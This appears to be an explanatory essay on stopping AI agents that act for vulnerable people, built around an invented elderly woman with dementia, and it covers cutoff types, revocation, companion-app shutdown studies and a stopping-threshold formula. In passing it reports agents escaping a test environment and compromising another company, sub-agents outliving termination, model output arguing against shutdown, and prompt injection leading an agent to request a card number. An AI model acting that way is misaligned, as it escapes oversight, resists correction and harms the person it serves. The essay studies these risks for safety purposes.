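# Shutting down or withdrawing an AI agent that acts for a vulnerable person

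## AI agents that act for vulnerable people, and the ways to stop them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and accounts to take actions, such as sending an email, submitting a form or moving money, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. The person an agent acts for is its principal, and the organisation that runs it and can switch it off is its provider. Agents make mistakes and drift from their instructions, and attackers sometimes take them over, so somebody needs a way to stop them. A cutoff is any mechanism or decision that stops some or all of an agent's actions, temporarily or permanently.

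When an AI agent is shut down, most users are only briefly inconvenienced because they can do its errands themselves. Someone who cannot do them, or who would not notice they were being missed, may suffer more from the shutdown than from the fault that prompted it. Lawmakers have barely begun to address this problem. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what must be preserved, or when the system may restart. The EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar mechanism, but does not settle who may use it or on what evidence.

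Mrs A., an invented example, is 82, has early dementia and has no relatives. A few years ago, while she still ran her own affairs, she set up an AI agent. It pays her rent and heating bill, renews her benefits every spring, and holds a record of the medical treatments she would want or refuse. She talks to it through a speaker in the kitchen.

### What the agent consists of

Singapore has an official framework for AI agents, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). A commentary on the legal-news site Mondaq lists the core components of an agent: a model, instructions, memory, planning and reasoning, and tools. Planning happens in the model, the trained system that reads and generates text. The instructions set the agent's role and limits, such as "pay only these four companies". The memory stores information from earlier conversations, including, for Mrs A., the record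 of her treatment wishes. The tools connect the agent to the bank, the benefits office and the speaker.

Credentials and sub-agents also matter a great deal when somebody wants to stop an agent. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let the agent use an account. Sub-agents are further agents that the main one starts and gives work to, as Mrs A.'s agent might start one each spring to handle the benefits form. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how sub-agents can keep running with nobody watching them after an operator terminates the agent that supervises them.

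The model by itself cannot do anything to Mrs A.'s bank account. Perez explains that when a model is asked to send an email, it outputs a request, and a conventional program with access to the email account sends the message. Even output that contains arguments against the model's own shutdown has no effect until the program executes it. An operator can therefore stop the program by revoking a credential or severing a connection, whatever the model produces. This is mostly reassuring, but it assumes that the agent cannot obtain other credentials or connections. Perez also reports that OpenAI agents under test in July 2026 broke out of their closed environment and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An agent that pays heating bills is very different from those agents, but the assumption still needs checking.

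Anyone who has to stop an agent also needs to know what parts it has. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a register entry for each agent that names its owner and operator and lists details including its model, memory stores, permitted tools and right to create sub-agents. Such an entry goes out of date, because an agent that began with permission to read a calendar may later gain access to payments without any change to its code. The paper recommends fresh approval whenever that happens, which is awkward in Mrs A.'s case because she is the person who would have to give it.

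### Acting for a principal

An agent acts for someone when what it does counts as done on her behalf, within limits she has set. People usually set those limits in software through clicks and form fields. South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that agents work from much less structured input, such as a scanned invoice with a spoken command or a long email thread with an instruction on top. The agent has to infer what the person wants and how much authority she has given it. When Mrs A. holds a letter up to the camera and says "deal with this", she might want the agent to pay it, dispute it or throw it away.

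The white paper also separates delegation from impersonation. An agent that impersonates its user logs in as the user, so the service cannot tell the two apart. Under true delegation, the agent has its own identity and proves that it acts on the user's behalf within a stated scope. Security engineers care about this distinction because it shows who did what, but it matters just as much for a cutoff. The bank can shut out an agent that uses Mrs A.'s password only by shutting her out too, whereas if the agent has its own key, the bank can cancel the key and still serve her at the counter. But agents that operate a website through the screen, as a person would, bypass the controls that services build for software, and they have little choice when a small office offers only a website.

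In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) starts from the principal-agent problem, in which anyone who delegates to a party with different incentives risks betrayal. Lawyers, physicians and guardians therefore owe a fiduciary duty. Its core is loyalty, which forbids them to profit at the client's expense without the client's consent. Conversational AI systems currently owe their users no such duty. Erickson wants one, and suggests that it could fall on the companies that design and deploy the systems, which answers the objection that a tool cannot be loyal. His argument concerns systems that give advice, but it seems to apply more strongly to an agent that can spend a person's money.

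Under common law, a principal can also end an agency relationship simply by revoking the agent's authority (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). This remedy works well for a principal who can see that something is wrong and can say so.

### Capacity and dependence

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. It can therefore vary between decisions and over time. On a good morning Mrs A. may be able to say whether she wants the agent to go on paying her rent, but unable to compare two operations. During an infection she may be unable to decide about the rent either, and a fortnight later she may be able to again. Knowing that she has dementia does not settle whether she can appoint an agent, widen its powers or dismiss it, because she might have capacity for one of these decisions and lack it for another.

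Some legal instruments take account of this change. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted in Singapore, describes the country's lasting power of attorney, under which the appointed person gains powers only after the principal has lost capacity. Mrs A.'s agent, by contrast, has worked for her since before the dementia, and nothing in its operation forces anyone to ask whether her original permission still covers what it does.

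For decisions about cutoffs, a vulnerable person is someone who would find it hard to protect her own interests if the agent failed or disappeared. Vulnerability in this sense is different from capacity, and a diagnosis is a poor guide to it. A man with the same dementia as Mrs A. is not very vulnerable if his wife checks the accounts every week. A previously healthy woman of fifty is vulnerable if she spends a month in intensive care and relies on an agent to pay her mortgage. Dependence also varies by task. Mrs A. could lose her agent's help with the heating bill and get by on reminder letters, but she might lose her benefits for good if nobody sent the form in time.

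Erickson also locates vulnerability in the relationship. The beneficiary is exposed because the fiduciary has knowledge and power that she lacks, and might use them against her. The definition above adds her vulnerability to losing the agent. Much of the subject's difficulty comes from the two rising together. The more an agent does for Mrs A., the more damage it can do if it goes wrong, and the more damage its removal does.

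### Five kinds of cutoff

People say an agent "was shut down" to describe quite different events. The table separates five of them by the part each one removes.

| Cutoff | What it cuts | What survives | Can someone reverse it? | What Mrs A. would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension: a stop meant to be temporary | The running program and its use of credentials | Memory, settings and the appointment itself | Yes, by design | Silence from the speaker, and later perhaps a reminder about an unpaid bill |
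| Narrowing: the loss of some powers | One or more tools or permissions, such as payments | Everything else | Yes, by restoring the permission | The agent still talks to her and reminds her, but no longer pays |
| Termination: the permanent end of one agent's authority for one principal | The authority and all credentials under it | Her records, if someone keeps or exports them, and other people's agents | Only by a new appointment | Her agent is gone for good |
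| Withdrawal: removal of a service from many users at once | The service, including every agent that runs on it | Whatever the provider chooses to keep | Only by the provider or the government that ordered it | The same silence, while every other user looks for help too |
| Retirement of the underlying model | The model alone | Instructions, memory, credentials and tools | Rarely, and never by her | A changed manner, and perhaps a familiar letter handled in an unfamiliar way |

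The column on reversal simplifies matters, because a suspension is temporary only if the agent can get its access back. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes OpenShell, a runtime from the chip company NVIDIA. When an operator restarts an agent's sandbox (the closed environment in which it runs), OpenShell issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones. If the operator deletes the sandbox instead, the frozen agent cannot resume. Restarting is fairly easy when the operator controls the credentials, but South notes that access to outside consumer services normally depends on the user approving a consent screen. If a suspension cancels the agent's permission to use the bank, and only Mrs A. can grant it again, her agent may resume with its memory intact but be unable to make payments. If the principal has lost the capacity to consent, such a suspension is in effect a termination.

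The same is true of terminating the agent. In principle Mrs A. can always appoint another, but in practice she can do so only if she has capacity at the time. A cutoff that would be a nuisance one year may therefore be irreversible the next.

Narrowing an agent's powers avoids some of this, because the appointment stays in force. Perez distinguishes "hard stops", which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from "soft stops", which take away its permissions or its access to tools. *Law at the Speed of AI* builds soft stops into a contract that reduces the agent's scope where full termination would cause significant loss, with remedies and notice periods agreed in advance. In a case like Mrs A.'s, if the fault lies in the payments, the provider can remove the agent's power to make them and leave the record of her treatment wishes where a hospital can find it. But narrowing works only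 if somebody knows which power is at fault. Mrs A. may also well go on assuming that the agent pays the rent, because it sounds as helpful as before.

Unlike the other four, withdrawal can have nothing to do with the agent or the principal. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on July 1. An agent built on one of those models could have been working correctly when the model was withdrawn, and nobody had examined the agent or asked who relied on it.

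Retiring a model need not stop the agent, since the provider can put a newer model behind the same program. Something similar already happened in ordinary use with Claude Fable 5, one of the models withdrawn in June: classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A full replacement changes the part of the agent that interprets Mrs A.'s mumbled instructions and reads the note about her treatment wishes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls for reapproval when a tool is added or its description changes. A new model can alter an agent's behaviour at least as much, so by the same reasoning it should need approval too, even though Mrs A. approved the old one.

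### Stopping the program and ending its authority

Each of these cutoffs can end the agent's computation, which is the running program, or its authority, which is its right to have its actions count. An operator can end either without ending the other.

If the bank cancels the agent's key but the program keeps running, the bank will refuse any payment the agent drafts. This protects the person's money from the agent, but her rent will be late because the agent can no longer pay it. If the provider instead stops the program and changes nothing else, the standing order that the agent set up last year will still go out on the first of the month. Perez writes that a halted system "leaves behind tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent".

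*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that an agent can still act after its controller has taken sensible steps to stop it. In the paper's central example, the controller asks the remote task to cancel and gets a confirmation, revokes the token (a digital key) that started the work, and checks that the local program has exited. All three steps succeed, but a queue at another company has already accepted a message from the agent, and a remote worker will carry it out. The confirmation shows only that somebody received the request to cancel. The revocation disables only one token, though other credentials may derive from it, and work already accepted may never check that token again. The program's exit shows only that the local program has stopped.

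They tested this in a small suite with no real outside providers. An already scheduled action still went through in runs that only sent a cancellation, and in a run that retired the authority centrally but set no block at the receiving end. The action was refused in runs that both retired the authority and set the block. If an outside service offers no way to query or block pending requests, their protocol records the result as "indeterminate", and a timeout does not change that to a success. Many of the offices Mrs A. deals with would probably produce this result.

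*Law at the Speed of AI* is more optimistic about revocation. It argues that revoking the agent's authority invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents, so the stop does not wholly depend on the agent's cooperation. This is right about credentials, but revoking them does not stop a message already in the queue. The legal argument is stronger, because revocation fixes the legal position of anything the agent attempts afterwards, whichever technical control eventually halts it. A payment that still goes through on Friday may therefore be unauthorised, and Mrs A. might have a claim, though she would need somebody to make it for her.

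Some residual authority is worth keeping for a dependent person, though engineers tend to treat it as a leak to close. The standing order for Mrs A.'s rent, for example, keeps her in her flat after her agent has stopped. Zhu and Wang warn against deleting everything that depends on a revoked authority, because shared work may also rest on a separate permission that is still valid. Their protocol lets such work continue if someone explicitly moves it onto that other permission. If Mrs A. herself once gave the bank a mandate for the rent, the payments can continue under that mandate after the agent stops. If the agent's permission was the only one behind them, a thorough cutoff will cancel them too.

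### The cut-off date of preferences

Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, study AI agents that represent people who have died. They expect many of these "generative ghosts" to begin as agents that act for a living person and continue after the death. They use the term "cutoff date" for the choice between a static ghost and an evolving one, which develops new interests or traits after the person dies. In their example, parents commission a ghost of their dead child. A static ghost would always talk like a small child, while an evolving one might grow up. What the agent knows about the world is a separate setting, so a ghost with a fixed personality could still hear about a wedding or an election. In this section, their term could be confused with a date for shutting an agent down.

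A cut-off date in this sense stops only the agent's learning. The agent keeps its credentials and goes on acting, perhaps for decades, on a picture of the person that no longer changes. The idea also applies to agents for living people, and Sim and colleagues list it among the design parameters for agents that speak for patients. Mrs A.'s record of treatment wishes needs a rule about which of her later remarks may alter it. If the agent keeps learning, something she says in fear one night could overwrite a choice she made with care. If it stopped learning on the day of her diagnosis, it would ignore a change of mind that she was fully able to make a year later. A person can have capacity for some decisions and not others, so one date for everything looks too crude. The agent might reasonably stop updating her wishes about resuscitation long before it stops updating her wishes about supper.

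Whether an agent can still act for a person is largely independent of how well its record reflects the person's wishes. A frozen record may still be good evidence of what the person wanted after the agent holding it has lost all power to act. An agent with full powers may be working from a record that is years out of date.

### What was in use in 2026

Agents that take actions were ordinary products by 2026. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents thirty highly agentic and widely used ones. The public knows rather little about how they stop. Perez, drawing on the index, reports that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, that 135 of 240 safety-related entries had no public information, and that developers revealed almost nothing about oversight or stop features.

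AI representations of the dead were also on the market, mostly in a modest form. According to *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), the most common generative ghost is the "deadbot", a chatbot that simulates how a dead person might speak. Morris and Brubaker also imagine ghosts that manage an estate or earn an income for the heirs, but these remained speculative.

ACPAgent, an AI system that Sim and colleagues built to decide for patients, did not get past the prototype stage. Fifteen people tried it in workshops on imagined resuscitation decisions, and Sim and colleagues judge that new regulation would be needed before it could act as a legal proxy. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, discusses chatbots that patients authorise to make medical decisions for them once they lose capacity, and calls for clarity about the chatbots' legal status. Evidence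 is also limited on agents that handle bills and benefits for people like Mrs A., so most of what is known about stopping them comes from general-purpose agents and engineering designs.

People can use an agent this way even though it has no legal status. Mrs A. needs only a general-purpose product, her bank password and an evening to tell the agent what she would want in hospital. The agent then does part of a representative's work, although no court or office has appointed it and perhaps only its provider knows it exists.

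## What happened when people lost an AI service they relied on

Research on the loss of AI services has mostly covered companions, the chatbots and robots that people talk to for company. This section uses those cases because they are the withdrawals with data, and because Mrs A.'s agent also keeps her company. However, none of these services held anyone's bank password or spoke for a patient in hospital.

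### A week's notice

Soulmate was an app that let users text or call an AI partner. At the end of September 2023, users learned that it would close in about a week. The company behind the app had changed hands and, as Futurism reported, was closing it, apparently for business reasons.

In *Deletion, departure, death*, Jaime Banks (2024) analysed 58 Soulmate users' answers to open questions, written in the days before and after the shutdown. She had seen users discussing the news online, got ethics approval within about 24 hours, as she told Scientific American, and asked for responses on their forum. Her speed makes the study especially valuable because users described their reactions at the time rather than recalling them a year later.

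Most of the 58 described the loss as a death, some metaphorically and some literally. Many planned for the end together with the companion, and most coped by saving its persona so that they could rebuild it on another service. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises Banks's finding that users who saw the persona as portable tried to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who saw it as part of the app mourned something irrecoverable. According to Syracuse University, where Banks works, a few were merely disappointed and others were deeply distraught. Banks told Scientific American that they knew the Soulmate chatbot was not a person but thought their feelings about it were real.

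The study's 58 participants were volunteers from a forum, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all users grieved. It also had no comparison group. In the week they had, participants said goodbye and copied things without help from the company. Mrs A. could probably manage the goodbye, but perhaps not the copying.

### How users interpret an ending

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study from the MIT Media Lab, examines why the same change devastates one user and only annoys another. The researchers collected 830,448 posts from five Reddit communities, two devoted to the companion apps Character.AI and Replika and three to chatbots or relationships with AI in general. Removing deleted and empty posts left 307,717. The two lead researchers read 500 of these at random and found that 50 concerned an ending of some kind, such as a shutdown,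 a changed model or the user's own decision to quit. They then had a language model search the whole set, and analysed about 800 posts by hand, in rounds, until two rounds in a row produced no new category. This method, grounded theory, builds categories from the material rather than testing a hypothesis fixed in advance.

The paper speaks of over 80,000 posts about endings, and I would not trust that number.

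The language model flagged endings in 86,551 posts, or 28% of the set, whereas the human readers found them in 10% of their sample. In that sample, 27 of the 68 posts the model picked were about something else. The true figure seems more likely to be near 30,000. These errors don't affect the findings, which come from posts that a person read.

Many users separated the companion from the company's system that ran it. Someone who thinks this way can believe that the companion is still there, unharmed, behind a new safety filter. Three further judgements went together with how people reacted:

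- **How human the companion was to them.** Users who gave it a name and called it a partner wrote about heartbreak. Users who called it "it" complained about the quality of the service.
- **Whether the change could be undone.** Users who thought so kept trying to undo it, for instance by feeding old conversations into new services. One called this an addiction and still could not stop. Those who took the loss as final tended to look back on it and move on.
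- **Who had caused it.** Users who blamed the company tried to rescue the companion, and those who thought the companion itself had changed rarely did. People who had ended things themselves reached the most closure, even when it hurt.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues explain the endless repairs using the psychologist Pauline Boss's idea of ambiguous loss, a loss that a person can neither confirm nor rule out.

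The pattern is plausible, but the causation could be reversed. Someone who deletes an app is probably already less attached to it. People who post to ask for help are still trying to fix something, so a forum will show a link between hope and repeated attempts at repair even if hope does no harm. The study is also based on single posts and does not follow anyone after the loss.

If the pattern does hold, suspensions pose a problem, because an honest notice has to say that the agent may come back, and believing that kept these users stuck. A fixed date for the next decision might help, though the study has no evidence on that.

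The paper's design proposals are based on the idea that a companion should have a known lifespan. In the mock-ups, the companion is a cloud that forms and later disperses. It proposes an ending, makes clear that the ending is final, and reviews what the user has learned. Role-play is labelled, has an exit button, and serves as practice for talking to people. Other screens prompt the user to write to a friend. The paper recommends that companies assess the psychological effect of an update beforehand, run old and new models side by side for a time, let the companion mention a coming change in conversation, and give users their records in an open format.

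Poonsiriwong and colleagues have not yet tested any of this with users. They also concede that a transition towards human company assumes the user has people to turn to. The advice on records and parallel running would carry over fairly easily to an agent like Mrs A.'s, but a prompt to contact her family would not.

### Services stopped for safety

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) describe what followed in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Replika's developer had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere, without telling them first. Companions that had flirted the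 day before now answered "let's change the subject". Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, the company let anyone who had joined before February 1 go back to the earlier version.

The update only narrowed what Replika offered, but many users still mourned. De Freitas and colleagues used software to label the tone of 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 and compared them. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to about 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. A controversy draws posters of every kind, so the share of posts that were negative is more informative than the number. That share rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022 and by four around another Replika update in June 2023.

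Those two comparisons make it hard to attribute the results to the season or to a general dislike of updates. But they do not measure anyone's health, and the people who posted in February were not necessarily the same people who posted in January.

Character.AI gave users under 18 about a month's notice and a gradual reduction in chat time, which is more than users got in the other cases here. The company had come under legal and regulatory pressure after a 14-year-old user died by suicide, and in October 2025 it announced that minors would lose open-ended chat by late November. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily cap of two hours, followed by the removal of open-ended chat. Minors kept access to the rest of the platform.

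The ban's effect on teenagers is hard to determine. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention several users who called it "absolute hell", but they found very little discussion of measures aimed at minors, which they suspect is for legal and privacy reasons. Teenagers who want to keep using the service despite the ban also have little reason to post about it.

The Tessa case comes closest to showing the problem of a missing fallback, the person or system that takes over after a cutoff. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, took down its chatbot Tessa after complaints that it had given dieting advice. At about the same time, the charity was also closing its human helpline. A chatbot that gives dieting tips to people with eating disorders ought to be stopped at once, and giving users notice would only have prolonged the harm. The stop was dangerous because the helpline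 was closing too. Do and colleagues list Tessa among four withdrawals that affected people with a particular health or developmental vulnerability, but they report no separate result for its users, so the harm from losing both services remains unmeasured.

### Services stopped for money or for a newer product

Moxie was a robot about a foot tall, built for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. It depended on the servers of its maker, Embodied, which ran out of money late in 2024 when a funding round collapsed. Embodied sent parents a letter to help them explain the shutdown to their children. It also released OpenMoxie, a project meant to preserve the robot's basic functions without the company.

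Do and colleagues classify the notice of the shutdown as adequate, but Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, call the shutdown abrupt and criticise OpenMoxie as late, unsupported and too technical for most families. Both descriptions may be fair, since a parent can know the shutdown date and still be unable to install OpenMoxie.

After videos of crying children spread on social media, Yang and colleagues surveyed public opinion about the shutdown. They showed 72 American adults a four-minute film made from four of the clips and asked who was responsible. Respondents named the company most often, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. Nearly as many supported requiring the service to continue as opposed it, and some opponents worried about unhealthy dependency. *RIP Moxie* (2026), a case study cited by Do and colleagues, found that the shutdown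 placed substantial emotional and technical burdens on families.

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, from ChatGPT. Users kept their accounts, and GPT-5 was at least as capable for most tasks, but users protested under the slogan #Keep4o. According to Do and colleagues' summary of Lai's analysis, some protesters depended on the model for practical work, others saw it as an irreplaceable companion, and much of the anger was about having no choice. OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

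GPT-4o may be the most relevant of these cases to an agent that represents someone. The provider considered its replacement an improvement, and by ordinary measures of capability it was, but some users said that what they relied on was gone. The same could happen if a provider replaced the model behind Mrs A.'s agent.

### Notice, reason and replacement compared

| Case | Reason for the stop | Notice | What users had afterwards |
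|---|---|---|---|
| Soulmate | Business, after a sale | About a week | Nothing from the company; most study participants saved the persona to rebuild it |
| Replika's erotic role-play | Regulator's order | None | The rest of the app, and the old version after seven weeks for earlier users |
| Tessa | Harmful advice | None | No NEDA helpline either |
| Moxie | Failed funding | Disputed | OpenMoxie, for families able to install it |
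| Character.AI, minors | Safety, under legal pressure | About a month, with a daily cap first | The rest of the platform |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | New product | None | GPT-5, and soon GPT-4o again for subscribers |

The six cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Do and colleagues made the best attempt to find out. They collected 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Safety, law or third-party rules accounted for 15 of them, commercial trouble for 11 and product development for five, with one event counted twice. In 20 of the 30, users got no adequate explanation beforehand, and in 22 they got no practical help, such as an export of their conversations, temporary access to the old model or a refund.

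For 19 of these events there was enough discussion on Reddit to measure. Do and colleagues ran about 7.1 million posts and comments through classifiers that detect expressions of anxiety, loneliness, suicidal thoughts and so on, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They also tracked three communities that the events did not touch, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Slightly simplified, their model of the level of distress $\eta$ in the community of event $i$ on day $t$ is

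$$\eta_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_i t + \mathbf{x}_{it}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\lambda}_i + D_{it}(\theta_i + \psi_i t)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the usual level, $\beta_i$ is the trend before the event, and $\mathbf{x}_{it}$ is the level in the three outside communities, weighted by $\boldsymbol{\lambda}_i$. $D_{it}$ is 0 before the event and 1 from the day it happens. So $\theta_i$ is the jump on that day, and $\psi_i$ is the change in the daily trend afterwards.

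For an event of average risk, the odds of a post expressing anxiety jumped by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. The last estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 25%. Stress then eased slightly from day to day.

This is the closest thing to a comparison group in the evidence on real withdrawals. The outside communities help rule out a general drop in mood across the internet, but they can't show how the same users would have felt if the service had continued. The choice of events also biases the result, because events in which users kept some access were included only if they had provoked a documented bad reaction.

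Among the differences between events, the evidence is strongest for what users lost and what help they got. When a stop took away something that had sustained the relationship, suicidal expression rose by a further 46% and loneliness by a further 35%, compared with milder changes. When the company gave no practical help, loneliness rose by a further 49%. The interval for that last figure runs from about 7% to more than 100%, because the model estimates the effects of four risk factors from only 19 events, so the increase is believable but its size is very uncertain.

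The evidence on advance notice is weaker. Poorly announced events showed no clear difference on the day itself. Depressive expression grew somewhat faster afterwards, but the uncertainty interval includes zero. The coding is also crude, because it counts both a week's and a month's notice as adequate. An experiment by Kim and colleagues, *No Time to Say Goodbye* (2026), gives better support for giving notice. As Do and colleagues report it, people whom the researchers warned before ending an immersive conversation with an AI felt less loss than those they cut off suddenly, and the difference was larger among people who were more attached. However, the conversation was a study session, and none of the participants had depended on the AI for years.

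Do and colleagues recorded the reasons for stopping a service but left them out of their model, so their results don't show whether people accept a safety stop more easily than a bankruptcy. The only evidence is one interview. When the Chinese AI app Doubao closed its custom agents, Sixth Tone spoke to a user named Li, who had once talked to hers for over five hours a day. She could understand the commercial and regulatory reasons, but objected to how blunt the shutdown was.

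The model also showed no clear difference for vulnerable groups. This is not reassuring, because only nine of the original 30 events were in that category, and Reddit posts would not include young children's own accounts of losing a robot. Do and colleagues still recommend extra preparation for such groups, based on earlier research.

### Whether anyone was better off

The clearest benefits appear among people who left by choice. In the MIT study, one user quit after recognising a harmful dependence, set strict rules against going back, and credited other people's support with getting through it. Another realised in conversations with an AI companion that they were transgender, came out in their offline life, and then said goodbye to the companion. None of the studies here shows that users gained from a withdrawal they did not want.

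Some people probably benefited from losing an AI companion. *Disrupted Companionship* reviews an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which found increases in several forms of distress among people who used AI companions. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 active users, many of whom had turned to a companion when lonely or grieving and gradually come to rely on it. The researchers say they cannot settle whether such reliance does good or harm. If it harms some people, being forced to stop could distress them for two weeks but leave them better off over the following year, and a 14-day study would miss that benefit.

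When De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users from Reddit, the users rated their relationship with Replika above the one with a close friend and below the one with a close family member. Another 120 users imagined permanently losing various things, and they expected to mourn Replika at 64 on a 100-point scale and a pet at 75. Such grief is a reason to handle a shutdown carefully, but it does not show that the provider wronged its users, since people also mourn partners they were right to leave.

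These findings apply only partly to an agent like Mrs A.'s. The companion users knew what they had lost and could write about it in public. Someone whose agent stops renewing her benefits may not notice until the money fails to arrive, and even then may not know why. The damage would appear as rent arrears, a lapsed claim or an operation she would have refused. Researchers would need records from landlords, benefits offices and hospitals to count such cases, and none of these studies used any.

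## When to stop an agent: evidence and the cost of each mistake

Whoever controls a cutoff can make two kinds of mistake. A false stop cuts off an agent that was working well, and a missed stop leaves a harmful one running. Perez illustrates both with the emergency button on an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button beside them, and he died ten days later. But anyone can also press the button for no reason, and the sudden halt can injure riders. Both mistakes are harder to see with Mrs A.'s agent, where a missed stop might look like a few odd payments and a false stop like a benefits claim that lapses in spring.

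### Grounds for a cutoff

Hardly any research covers the grounds for stopping agents that act for dependent people, so Mrs A.'s case has to serve as the test.

The clearest reason to stop an agent is an action that harms her or that she never authorised. Often only one of these is true. If her instructions list four companies and the agent pays a fifth, the fifth may be a fraudster, or it may be her old heating company under a new name. If the agent renews a useless insurance policy every year because she once told it to, it is doing what she authorised but wasting her money. One unauthorised payment is reason enough to block that payment and remove the agent's power to add payees. It is a weak reason to stop the agent from also sending reminders and handling her benefits form, unless the same fault could affect those tasks.

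An agent can drift from Mrs A.'s wishes without taking any single bad action. Suppose she once grumbled about the price of gas, the agent has encouraged her to save ever since, and by January she is sitting in a cold kitchen. Every step followed from something she said. To catch this, somebody needs a record of what she originally wanted and has to work out whether she or the agent has changed. Usually the provider can correct the instructions and leave the agent on. Drift in the record of her treatment wishes is more serious, because a hospital may consult that record only once and then act on it.

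A conflict of interest can justify a cutoff before anything has gone wrong. If the provider starts to earn commission from an energy company, the agent's choice of tariff becomes suspect even if that tariff is the cheapest. A principal with capacity can hear about the commission and accept it, as Erickson's account of loyalty allows. If Mrs A. cannot follow the explanation, her silence is not consent, and the provider should stop the agent from choosing the tariff but can let it go on paying the bill.

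Stopping everything at once is most justified when an outsider has taken over the agent. This can happen through prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as a letter held up to its camera. Nobody can then rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing, and it may ask the person it acts for, in its usual friendly voice, for a card number on a thief's behalf. Removing only some of the agent's powers is risky here, because investigators do not yet know which ones the thief controls.

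When Mrs A. loses capacity, the agent has done nothing wrong. But she can no longer spot its errors or dismiss it, which removes a safeguard, and she now needs it more. Her loss of capacity is a good reason for somebody to review the agent's appointment, but not for the agent to stop paying her rent.

Her dementia will not reverse, but confusion caused by an infection may clear. If it does, the agent should hand back whatever decisions it took over, even if it has been making them better than she will, because they are hers to make.

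After Mrs A. dies, the agent has nobody to act for. Its power to spend should end, and its records should go to whoever settles the estate. But if the agent were shut down because of a false report of death, from a clerical error or fraud, Mrs A. would lose her payments and reminders while still alive and would struggle to prove the mistake. A provider could hold unusual payments at the first report and terminate the agent only after seeing a death certificate.

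A provider's commercial reasons for closing a service have nothing to do with Mrs A. or how well her agent works. Moxie's maker ran out of money, and evidence about any particular child's robot played no part in the closure. A company may have every right to do this, but it can't defend the closure as protection for her. It then owes her mostly notice and a fallback.

### A threshold for stopping

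Many of these grounds first reach a decision-maker as a suspicion, and how strong the suspicion must be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent is harmful, $H$ the harm it would do if left on, and $W$ the harm that stopping it would do to Mrs A. Leaving it on costs $pH$ on average. Stopping it costs $W$ whether or not the suspicion was right, because she loses its help either way. So stopping is better when

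$$pH > W, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{W}{H}.$$

If $H = 100$ and $W = 30$, on any scale, the threshold is 30%. If a fallback cuts $W$ to 5, perhaps because a social worker can take over the bills the same afternoon, the threshold drops to 5%. A good fallback therefore justifies stopping the agent on weaker evidence.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one agent in a hundred is harmful, and a monitoring program flags 90% of the harmful agents and 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 agents, it will flag 90 harmful ones and 495 good ones, so a flagged agent has about a 15% chance of being harmful. That is high enough to justify a stop when the fallback works and $W$ is 5, but not when there is no working fallback and $W$ is 30. If a provider stops every flagged agent, 495 of the 585 stops will be false, which is tolerable only if the fallback works. Stopping all 585 does 2,925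 units of harm with a working fallback, which is better than the 9,000 from leaving them all on, but 17,550 without one, which is worse.

If $W$ is larger than $H$, the threshold exceeds 100% and no evidence can justify a full stop. For example, an agent that overpays the heating bill by a few pounds a month is certainly harmful. But if its user would lose her benefits without it, she is still better off with it until a fallback exists.

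Counting $W$ even when the agent is harmful seems to fit Mrs A. better, because an agent that is stealing from her may also be renewing her benefits. If losing a harmful agent were no loss, $W$ would count only when the agent was good. The condition would then become $pH > (1-p)W$, or $p > W/(H+W)$, which lowers the first threshold from 30% to 23% and barely changes the second.

It also matters whose costs are counted. A provider may have to repay what its agent takes, but it will seldom pay for a lapsed benefits claim that it never hears about. If it bears all of $H$ but only 5 of the 30 in $W$, it will stop the agent at 5%, even though she has no fallback. A provider that expects nobody to trace the theft to its agent has the opposite bias and will keep the agent running, because it still collects the subscription.

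### What the formula leaves out

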